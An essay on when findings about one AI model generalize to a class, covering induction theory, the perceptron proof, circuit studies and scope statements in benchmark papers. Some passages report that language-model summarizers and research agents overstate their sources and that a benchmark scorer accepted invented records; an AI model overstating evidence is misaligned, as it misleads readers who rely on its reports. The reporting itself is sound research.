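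People seem to generalize from a single case more readily for some properties than for others. In 1983, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked 46 psychology students to imagine exploring an island. The students read about 1, 3 or 20 examples of something invented, such as an element or a tribe, and guessed what percentage of all its members or samples shared a property. After reading that one sample of the element "floridium" conducted electricity, students most often guessed that 100% of samples would. They were much more cautious about whether the men of an invented tribe were obese, even after reading about 20 obese men.

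The students' reasons fit their guesses. For conductivity, 31 of the 46 mentioned that samples of an element are alike, and those students guessed 98% on average. For obesity, 31 mentioned that people differ, and their average guess was 53%.

The experiment doesn't show that people judge variability correctly. In an earlier experiment, students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a student make a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and then predicted what others at that student's university would choose. They generalized more readily when the student came from the other university. People may therefore treat a group as more uniform when they know it less well, so anyone who has used only one or two models has reason to be cautious about generalizing from one model to "AI".

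### Bismuth and wax

*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) discusses Mill's question by comparing two inferences with the same form. One infers that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other infers that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Chemistry textbooks routinely rely on inferences like the one about bismuth. The wax inference is unsafe because "wax" is a general name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

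For Norton, the inference about bismuth is justified by the fact that samples of the same chemical element generally have the same physical properties. Under the slogan "All induction is local," he argues that no universal rule could replace such facts. For example, a rule that we may generalize only within "uniform" classes doesn't help until we know which classes are uniform, and we need facts about bismuth and wax to find that out.

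The fact about elements covers only some properties. Samples of bismuth differ in shape, for example. It also has exceptions, such as sulfur, which has several forms with different melting points. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, therefore describes the justification as a defeasible reason (one that further evidence could overturn) to think that a sample represents its population within a reasonably narrow margin of error.

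*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes about induction concern its standards and aims, not facts about the world. Standards do matter here, because two researchers could agree about everything known about Transformers and still disagree about how much risk of error is acceptable in a claim about all of them. But they would need facts about Transformers to estimate that risk.

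For forecasting accuracy, "Transformer" is a name like "wax", because it covers networks that share attention but differ in most other components. It is more like "bismuth", the name of a single element, for a property that follows from the equation for attention. Whether Transformers are a uniform class therefore depends on the property in question.

### A proof that covers every member

A mathematical proof can cover a whole class without anyone testing a single member. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved several results of this kind about an early type of neural network. A perceptron computes a set of features of a figure $X$, each with the value 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold:

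$$\sum_{\varphi} \alpha_{\varphi}\,\varphi(X) > \theta.$$

Training adjusts the weights $\alpha_\varphi$ and the threshold $\theta$ but not the features $\varphi$. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each feature depends only on points within some fixed distance of one another. Minsky and Papert proved that no such perceptron can determine whether a figure is connected (all in one piece).

They consider a figure much longer than that distance. It starts out disconnected, becomes connected if either end alone is changed in a certain way, and is disconnected again if both ends are changed. Let $s$ be the weighted sum for the original figure. If the perceptron classifies this figure correctly, then $s \le \theta$. Changing the left end adds $a$ to the sum, and changing the right end adds $b$. Each change on its own connects the figure, so correct classification requires $s+a>\theta$ and $s+b>\theta$,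 which means $a$ and $b$ are both positive. No feature is wide enough to cover both ends, so changing both gives $s+a+b$. This sum also exceeds $\theta$, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

The proof holds for any weights, so it applies to every diameter-limited perceptron, regardless of training method or amount of data. Requiring 59 failures in a row, the number needed to put the share of successful members below 5%, is unnecessary here.

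But the conclusion applies only to models that meet the assumptions. Minsky and Papert write that there is "little to say about all perceptrons in general", because a feature that can depend on the whole figure could compute the answer by itself, so they studied restricted families. If the restriction limits how many points a feature can depend on, but not how far apart they are, the result is closer to a minimum requirement than a proof of impossibility. On a 100 by 100 grid whose edges wrap around, a perceptron that recognizes connected figures needs features that each depend on many hundreds of points.

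A one-layer perceptron can't tell whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different, whatever its weights. But *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) discusses a network with more layers that learned to do this. It needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle, which is very slow for a task with four possible input pairs, but this one network was enough to refute the claim that no neural network could learn the task.

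### How the proof became a verdict on neural networks

According to Papert, people read the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, when it had shown much less. He blames AI researchers' habit of judging a mechanism in general instead of asking which tasks it suits, and the competition for funding. He points out that more than half of the book covers things that perceptrons *can* do. Papert was defending his own work and acknowledged that he wasn't neutral, but he also conceded that the book misleadingly suggested one-layer networks were the heart of the field.

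The book did encourage the broader reading in one place. Minsky and Papert mentioned their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was wrong, since today's language models are networks with many layers. But in the full sentence, reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, Minsky and Papert called testing this judgment "an important research problem". Many readers missed the distinction they had made between what they had proved and what they suspected.

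Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the decline of neural network research. Researchers had known about the main problems for years before its proofs appeared, though in the popular account the proofs halted the research. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used the same two-input task to illustrate the limits of one-layer networks. He noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general way to train them. In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, published a list of open problems and called separating a figure from its background one of the "most baffling". Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to train networks with several adjustable layers, failed, and had largely moved on to adaptive antennas by the mid-1960s.

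A sociological account puts more weight on what happened after the proofs were published. According to this account, they became the official reason for abandoning neural networks because a rival approach, using programs that manipulate symbols, was by then well established and controlled much of the funding. A contributor to the online discussion *The Perceptron Controversy* adds that the hardware for large neural networks would have been unaffordable at the time anyway. These explanations can all be partly true, in which case the theorem was one reason among several, and the failure to train larger networks was probably better evidence against the field's prospects than anything in the book.

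That failure was still weak evidence of a permanent limit, because it covered only the training methods people had tried. The argument that Transformers must lose temporal information applied a correct result about attention without position codes to networks that have them. The popular reading of *Perceptrons* was wrong in much the same way.

### Do different models share mechanisms?

Proofs are rare for networks as complicated as language models. A shared mechanism can also justify generalizing from one model, in the way that ink marks in the training data gave reason to expect the same fault in any accurate skin-cancer model. But researchers first have to decide what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms might match:

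| Respect | Example of a claim about several models |
|---|---|
| Function | They all have attention heads that do a certain job |
| Position | The heads are about halfway through the network |
| Development | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation | The heads come in the layer just after heads that do another job |
| Configuration | The heads' weights lie in a particular region of the space of possible weights |

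Trott thinks two sets of components only need to match in function to count as doing the same thing. Other kinds of match may or may not hold, each independently of the rest. For example, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary in a standard Transformer, so there is no reason to expect it to match even between models that differ only in their random seed.

Trott's experiment on heads that attend to the preceding token illustrates the difference. Trott scored every head at 16 points in training, using ten English stories. The score was the share of a head's attention that went to the preceding token, averaged over a sentence. A single curve, fitted to the highest-scoring head in each model across all four sizes, accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. But in the smallest size, the heads tended to appear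 in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. One model would therefore have been enough to estimate roughly when such heads develop, but not which layer they appear in.

A plausible reason the models agree on timing is that they all learn to predict the next token, and the token just before it is nearly always useful for that. Trott suggests that mechanisms so closely tied to the training task are the best candidates for generalization. The usefulness of the previous token is the kind of fact Norton has in mind, and it would apply to many language models outside the Pythia suite. It wouldn't justify the same confidence about a mechanism for telling jokes, for example. Trott also measured only which tokens the heads attended to, not whether this affected the models' predictions.

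In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) measured effects on predictions. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected components that account for most of a model's performance on a task. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a candidate circuit, they kept its activity unchanged and replaced the rest of the network's activity with its activity on a version of the sentence in which Mary gave the drink. If the model still gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit accounted for most of its performance. They accepted the smallest circuit they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

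They repeated this throughout training for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four simple tasks. The heads that copy the correct name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, just before or while the models improved at the task. Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model still did the task just as well because other heads took over.

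The method for solving the task stayed much the same despite these changes. Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps in the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training, then measured how much each step contributed at other times and in larger models. The contributions were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. The method differed slightly between sizes, since the larger models used a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model did not use.

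A finding about the steps therefore carried over from one Pythia model to another, but a finding about a particular head might not hold even for the same model later in training. Heads of the same type also had opposite effects in two families of Transformer. In the model where researchers first described this circuit, heads that suppress repeated words made performance worse by lowering the probability of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that such heads improved performance in the Pythia models because they mainly suppressed the wrong name. A researcher who had studied only one family would have predicted the wrong effect in the other.

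### Agreement and trends

A record of similar results across configurations can justify relying on one of them, even if nobody understands why they agree. If many training runs of the same recipe with different seeds have scored within a point of each other on a test, the next run probably will too. But the record has to be for the same property that the new result measures. For example, the BERT checkpoints' close agreement on accuracy in the pronoun test would have been a poor reason to trust a gender-bias score from a single checkpoint.

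It also helps to know why the models agree. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn the most frequently useful skills first. This would explain why the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, learned these tasks at similar times. If so, the timing should carry over to another model trained on that data, but perhaps not to a model with the same architecture trained mostly on computer code. The evidence might then support a conclusion about models trained on this data, but not about Transformers in general.

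A trend across sizes can extend a finding to models larger than any in the study, but it takes several configurations to establish one, and the trend may not continue. On the task with John and Mary, Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned faster than the 160-million-parameter model, but the models with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as the smallest one. Someone who had tested only the models up to 2.8 billion might have wrongly predicted that larger ones would learn at least as fast. The reversal was more severe for the change to the Transformer that improved accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters but broke training at 3 billion.

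In 1969, Minsky and Papert warned that experiments were of no use if they ignored limits that would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size". They calculated that for some tasks, the ratio between a perceptron's largest and smallest weights grows faster than exponentially with the number of points in the image. Experimenters could see a small perceptron do well on such a task and have no sign that a large one would be impractical. A trend is more trustworthy if there is some explanation of what causes it and what might stop it.

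### Flies, yeast and language models

Biologists face a similar problem when they study a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, to learn about many others. The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli distinguish between a model organism's representational target, the phenomenon it helps to explain, and its representational scope, the range of species to which the findings should apply. We might learn a great deal from an experiment on flies about how a gene affects their development, but we would need separate evidence that it does the same in mammals.

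In 1987 Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse found that a human gene could take over the job of a defective yeast gene that controls cell division. This fairly direct evidence gave them good reason to think that yeast and people control cell division, or at least an important part of it, in similar ways. It provided little evidence about whether yeast is a good model for anything else.

Species also share ancestors, which gives biologists a reason to expect similarities and some idea of where to expect more. Language models have no common descent in the biological sense, although developers copy each other's designs and train on overlapping data. Trott hopes for a "phylogeny" of models that would predict which ones share which mechanisms. Nobody has one yet, so researchers who generalize from a single model have to justify doing so for that model and that finding. For a mechanism as simple as attending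 to the preceding token, the shared training task and evidence from a few dozen small models may be enough.

### When a second training run costs too much

Nobody can afford to train the largest models several times, which is the usual objection to demands for more evidence, but this mainly affects claims about training procedures. A researcher who wants to make a claim about language models in general can often test existing models from several developers. This costs far less than training and would reveal more about that class than retraining one model with new seeds.

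If the claim is about a training procedure, small models can provide some of the evidence. If a property varies between seeds of the small Pythia models, one large model is a poor basis for generalizing about it. A property that is stable in small models might still vary in large ones, so the argument also requires some evidence that size makes no difference. Compute limits this work too. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit analysis for this reason. For the larger models they included, they used only about a third of the available checkpoints to check whether the method stayed the same during training.

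Training a second large model is expensive, so it is unreasonable to dismiss a study just because it covers only one. The expense doesn't make a claim about untested models any more likely to be true, but researchers can still report what the one model does, use it to refute a universal claim, or generalize a property that they have independent reason to expect other models to share.

For some purposes, the model class doesn't matter much. Chris Olah and colleagues, whom Trott quotes, wrote in 2020 that if mechanisms mostly differed between networks, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models "of particular societal importance". A dangerous fault in a model that millions of people use is worth finding and fixing even if no other model has it. But, as Olah and colleagues noted, such models keep changing, so even researchers who care about only one product need to know which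 findings will still hold for the next version.

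## What should a scope statement say, and does it help?

In a scope statement, researchers specify which models, data and conditions a finding covers, and why they expect it to hold in cases they have not tested. Readers need this information to judge a claim about a model class. But there is little evidence that scope statements change what readers conclude, and adding one may have very little effect if the paper's main conclusion stays as broad as before.

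### How much difference a few words make

A class claim without a quantifier, such as "Transformers forecast poorly", is a generic. According to UC Santa Cruz (2019), Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues found generic language in 89% of the research summaries from nearly 1,150 psychology articles. Maureen Callanan, one of the researchers, contrasts what the five-year-olds in a study did with "what 5-year-olds do". The difference matters because most research in developmental psychology is on white, middle-class children.

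DeJesus and colleagues also found that small changes in wording, such as leaving out "some people" or using the present tense instead of the past, affected how important readers thought a finding was. Their summary in TheScienceBreaker gives the example of writing that people with dysphoria "are", rather than "were", less sensitive to positive information. Scientists may not expect this effect. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople judged scientific generics to be more generalizable and more credible than most scientists did. Two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated them higher still.

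Many people now read a language model's summary instead of the paper, so careful wording can also disappear after publication. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. These are the shares of texts with such conclusions when five of the newer models summarized 100 medical abstracts:

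| Text | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The most common change was from a statement with a quantifier to a generic. In one case, the original reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall. Where Peters and Chin-Yee could set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, the odds were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. So the result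 depends partly on how the model is run, as benchmark scores do.

For 100 medical articles, they also compared summaries from three models with summaries by human experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. The rate of such conclusions was higher by a smaller factor. If 40% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that about 76% of the model summaries did, which is 1.9 times the human rate.

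Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader conclusions were justified, and they counted even a change of tense as a generalization. Four of the ten models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Claude, were not significantly more likely to generalize than the original abstracts. The paper's title refers to language models in general, so it is broader than the results. The abstract's phrase "many widely used LLMs" fits the results better.

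All of those models are now out of date, but newer systems also overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports about them. For each main conclusion in a report, they collected evidence for and against it from the documents the report cited, then rated how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. On every dataset, at least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially overstated. The share was about a quarter for GPT Sol 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The ratings were automated, so the exact shares are less certain than the large differences between systems.

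### Forms, checklists and cards

In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a section on "Constraints on Generality". *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* says that researchers should use this section to list the features of the participants, materials, procedure and context that they think the result depends on, and those they think make no difference. They should also mention factors that might matter but that they did not vary. Someone who repeats the study can then tell which changes should leave the result intact. In a forecasting study, for example, researchers would have to decide whether the result depends on the length of the look-back window.

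NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist in which they state whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. According to the guidance, claims should match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalize. The checklist includes the right question, but authors answer it about their own claims.

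The model card that Moretti and colleagues propose for forecasting is more specific. It is a template for recording design choices, and their paper groups the important ones under four headings:

- whether all series share the same parameters;
- how the model prepares its data, and what outside information it receives, such as the day of the week;
- how it processes time;
- how it uses the relations between series.

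Moretti and colleagues note that readers can often find such choices only in the code. Completed cards would have shown, for example, that TimeMixer has series-specific parameters and iTransformer does not, but measuring how much that difference mattered would still have taken an experiment.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) goes further by limiting the conclusion itself. An agent benchmark tests a language model inside a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and may handle part of the task. On ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark, a Claude model and a Kimi model both averaged 97.5 points, but a script without any language model got 96.8. The scaffold handled errors, removed duplicates and submitted the results. The scorer mainly checked the format of the answer and the report that came with it, so invented records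 scored the same as correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues made the models do the scaffold's work themselves and compared their answers with the true records, eight models averaged between 0 and 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their "validity card" gives each benchmark a licensed claim, the strongest reading its scores support:

| What an audit finds | Strongest claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer detects wrong answers, the model makes the important decisions, and others can replay the run | The model has the ability | – |
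| The scorer checks the outcome, but the scaffold varies without control | The model and scaffold perform this well together | τ-bench |
| The scorer checks only the form of the answer and the model's own report | The model's report meets the requirements | ComtradeBench as released |
| The scorer checks whether a command fits its specification, and nobody has examined the scaffold | The model writes commands that fit the specification | BFCL |

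Because the ladder is fixed, authors can't choose a more flattering interpretation after seeing the scores. But the card only limits what authors can say the scores measure. Even if a benchmark supports a claim about ability, authors need separate grounds for extending that claim to models they have not tested.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examine how researchers check benchmarks. A common method is to edit the questions and see whether the scores change only when they should. Such checks can go wrong without leaving any sign in the results. CrowS-Pairs, for example, is a test of social bias that pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. A Mistral model's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but the software had marked the more stereotyped sentence as the right answer. Li and colleagues want a result to pass six checks before anyone treats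 it as confirmed:

1. The edits reach the text that the scorer actually reads, and the scorer can interpret the answers.
2. The model does clearly better than a trivial baseline on the original questions.
3. Edits that should not matter have a large enough effect to serve as the denominator of a ratio.
4. The error bars keep each edited question paired with its original.
5. The authors disclose whether a good model should change its answer when the content changes.
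6. After every bug fix, the authors inspect the outputs and add a test for that bug.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark in the paper passed all six checks. No combination could have passed, because Li and colleagues had not fully implemented the last two, so the result is not evidence against the benchmarks. They acknowledge that these checks are incomplete and present the work as a single case study of two models and five benchmarks, whose generality is untested.

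### Five things to include

These forms overlap, and together they cover most of what a reader needs. A good scope statement for a benchmark study would include:

- what the researchers tested, with exact models, versions and data;
- what they held fixed, such as the training recipe, tuning budget and prompt;
- which kind of class claim they are making (about some members, all, the average, the best, or a comparison with another class);
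- how far they expect the result to extend, and why;
- what result would contradict them.

Settings that look minor can change a benchmark score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-8B on a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the maximum length of its answers. It scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma then scored one set of answers with three programs for finding the final number in the text, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A reader who didn't know these settings couldn't tell whether a low score was due to the model or to how it was tested.

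The forms help less with stating whether a claim covers some, most or all of a class, since none of them clearly prompts authors to choose. Zhao and colleagues, who found no benefit from most of the Transformer modifications they retested, give a brief example of how to do this. They write that their set of modifications is "not a census of the post-2021 catalogue, nor a random sample". They then limit the phrase "most modifications do not transfer" to "this curated set", and repeat that limit in the abstract. They also explain that, to be included, each method had to modify a standard Transformer, come with enough detail to reproduce it, and have at least one published test on a model with 500 million parameters or more. Readers can therefore tell that a different set might give a different result.

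Adding that the methods were not tuned separately would improve the sentence, because the lack of tuning limits the conclusion at least as much as the choice of methods does. "Most modifications in this curated set do not help when we add them without tuning" would include both limits in 15 words.

The reason for a limit is often as useful as the limit itself. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) tests a way of correcting automatic ratings of AI agents so that they better match experts' ratings. Its conclusions cover only the four configurations in the data, because the same tasks recur for each agent. New models, scaffolds or tasks would need a separate evaluation. A reader can infer from this reason that a better study would test the correction on new agents doing new tasks.

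### Rewriting an abstract in three steps

Suppose a researcher submits this abstract:

> Transformers cannot predict hospital admissions. A simple linear model outperforms them, which proves that attention is unsuitable for medical time series. Hospitals should use linear models instead.

The imaginary experiment behind it used hourly admissions at one hospital. It tested only one Transformer, with its published settings and a 96-hour window. The linear model had a 336-hour window, and the researcher reported its best result from 20 settings. On average, the Transformer's forecasts were off by 4.6 patients an hour and the linear model's by 4.1.

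The first step is to replace the classes with the configurations:

> At one hospital, a Transformer with its published settings and a 96-hour window predicted hourly admissions with an average error of 4.6 patients. A linear model with a 336-hour window, the best of 20 settings, had an average error of 4.1.

This version is accurate, and readers can see that the linear model had more history and more tuning. It leaves them to work out what follows, so the next step is to add the kind of claim that the result supports:

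> A Transformer therefore does not always predict admissions better than a linear model. Because the models differed in history and tuning, our comparison does not show which type is better.

One configuration is enough for this conclusion, which only rejects a claim about every Transformer. If the researcher also wants to generalize, the last step is to give a reason and a way to prove it wrong:

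> Admissions at this hospital follow a weekly cycle, and a 96-hour window does not include the same hour of the previous week. We expect other models without calendar information to lose accuracy with such short windows at hospitals with a similar cycle. If this Transformer does no better with a 336-hour window, our explanation is probably wrong.

The claim is now about models with short windows instead of Transformers, and the researcher has a reason to expect similar results from other short-window models. It is still a prediction, but it is more useful to a hospital than the original advice because lengthening the window may be easier than replacing the model. Where space is short, one sentence is enough: "At one hospital, a tuned linear model predicted admissions better than an untuned Transformer with less history." Rewording the claim does not replace running the Transformer again with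 the longer window, which would take little extra work.

### Do foundation models forecast index futures?

A time-series foundation model is a forecaster that has learned from many datasets and can predict a new series without further training. The title of Upadhyay (2026), *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, refers to the whole class of these models. Upadhyay tested five of them on futures contracts whose prices follow a stock index: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex.

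The models predicted how far the prices of Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures would move over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. Upadhyay tried four forms of input, such as raw prices and price changes, giving 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market. None beat the benchmark, a forecast that the price would not change, and the best had an error about 0.7% higher. On a later set of 39 trading days, none of 120 combinations beat it either.

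Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before scoring any forecasts on the main test data, which ran from January 2025 to spring 2026. This prevents a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking one. But the plan is recorded in Upadhyay's own time-stamped files, which Upadhyay acknowledges is weaker than an independent registry.

The 160 failures provide much less evidence about the class than 160 independent failures would, because they involve only five models and two closely related markets. If the five models were random draws from all time-series foundation models, their failure would still be compatible with up to 45% of the class succeeding. They are not random draws, so the 45% figure is only a rough guide.

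A better reason to generalize is that price movements over a few minutes are close to unpredictable, so any model that sees only recent prices and trading volumes has very little to work with. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, did about as well as the no-change forecast, with errors between 0.6% lower and 0.2% higher. The answer to the title's question would therefore probably be much the same for many other kinds of model. But the foundation models also tend to predict movements where there is nothing to predict. When Upadhyay gave them real price changes with randomly chosen directions, they forecast moves about as large as on the original data.

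Upadhyay also checked what the study could have detected by creating artificial series in which each one-minute change tended to go in the same direction as the one before. When the direction repeated less than about 60% of the time, even a forecaster that knew the rule rarely passed the test for skill, so the study could easily have missed a real pattern that weak. When the direction repeated 80% of the time in the Nasdaq series, ridge regression passed in all 11 trials at five minutes, TiRex in three and Chronos-2 in none, although both foundation models recovered part of the pattern. Ridge regression had an advantage because it had trained on series of the same kind.

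A scope statement for the study might contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What Upadhyay tested | Five named models on two index futures, 5 to 120 minutes ahead, from January 2025 to spring 2026 |
| What stayed fixed | No further training, a history of 400 steps, and a no-change forecast as the benchmark |
| Kind of claim | None of the five models beat the benchmark, so success on general forecasting benchmarks does not guarantee success here |
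| Expected reach, and why | Other models that see only recent prices and volumes, because these returns are close to unpredictable |
| What would contradict it | For the expectation, a model of this kind whose error on new data is reliably at least 0.5% below the benchmark's |

The 0.5% threshold is the smallest improvement that Upadhyay decided in advance to count. Most of the other entries are also in the paper. Upadhyay explicitly declines to generalize to other domains, other financial targets or fine-tuned models, and does not claim that returns are unpredictable or that no profitable signal exists. For a simple strategy that traded on each forecast, the confidence intervals included a profit after costs in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations.

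Upadhyay was equally careful with a favourable result. In a separate experiment, Kronos, a foundation model for financial data, forecast next-day returns. Its forecasts for the later S&P 500 data passed the tests of both ranking and trading profit. Upadhyay reports this but does not claim it as a success, because it was one of four results examined after the main test of the Nasdaq forecasts had failed.

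The abstract concludes that people should not assume that benchmark success carries over to "low-signal domains such as intraday returns". Two futures are a small sample, but they are enough for this conclusion, because a single good counterexample makes the assumption unsafe. A claim that success *never* carries over would need far more evidence. A fair answer to the title's question is that success showed no sign of carrying over for these five models, and there is good reason to doubt that it would for similar ones.

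### Objections, and the evidence so far

One objection is that scope statements make claims too narrow to be useful. If researchers only report what one model did on one dataset, readers have to do the generalizing, usually with less knowledge of the experiment. Peters and Chin-Yee, despite their worries about language models, accept that justified generalizations are an essential part of science. A Constraints on Generality section partly answers this objection, because researchers must also name the features they think make no difference. These judgments may be wrong, but then other researchers can correct them.

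A precise scope statement can also be short. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested six foundation models on forecasts that depend on a planned action with no precedent in the data, such as a new price or medical treatment. Its abstract reports that no model is "consistently reliable in our benchmark". The words "in our benchmark" limit the claim, but the finding is still informative because errors were higher with unprecedented actions in 52 of 54 comparisons.

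Authors might also write boilerplate, such as "our results may not generalize to other models." That sentence would fit almost any paper, so a form that accepts it achieves nothing. Asking authors what result would contradict their claim is probably the best protection, because they have to refer to their own experiment to answer. Reviewers would still have to read the answer and object if it was empty.

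Authors can also state the limits carefully and then ignore them. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a systematic review of medical papers, found that 62.9% mentioned limits on how far their results generalize, but 52.2% of those papers still drew conclusions that went beyond the people they had studied. The review's figures imply a rate of about 56% for the papers that mentioned no limits, so the two groups hardly differed. A paragraph on limits is therefore a poor sign of a restrained conclusion. Writing one could still have an effect that this comparison hides, since authors who plan to make a broad claim may be more likely to add a caveat.

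Moving the limits into the abstract may not be enough. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, ran a randomized trial with 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. Each read one abstract of a review that favoured a treatment, and half of the abstracts included one or two sentences on limitations. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the results was 4.4 with those sentences and 4.6 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a drop of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large effect on these readers is unlikely.

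Most of the sentences added in the trial were about the quality of the evidence, such as biased studies or unpublished results, so it was not quite a test of scope statements. Only two of the 30 abstracts had a limitation about whether the evidence was direct enough for the question, which is the closest kind to a limit on scope. The researchers also left the abstracts' conclusions unchanged. DeJesus and colleagues changed the wording of the finding itself, and that did affect readers. The two studies differed in their readers and questions, but together they suggest that authors should put the limit in the same sentence as the claim.

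Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with benchmark papers, or measured whether the NeurIPS checklist or model cards lead authors to make narrower claims. A trial with readers would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people the same benchmark result with a broad conclusion, a broad conclusion followed by a caveat, or a conclusion that names the models tested, and then ask how well they expect a model outside the study to do. They could also have language models summarize the three versions, and count how often the summaries keep the limit.
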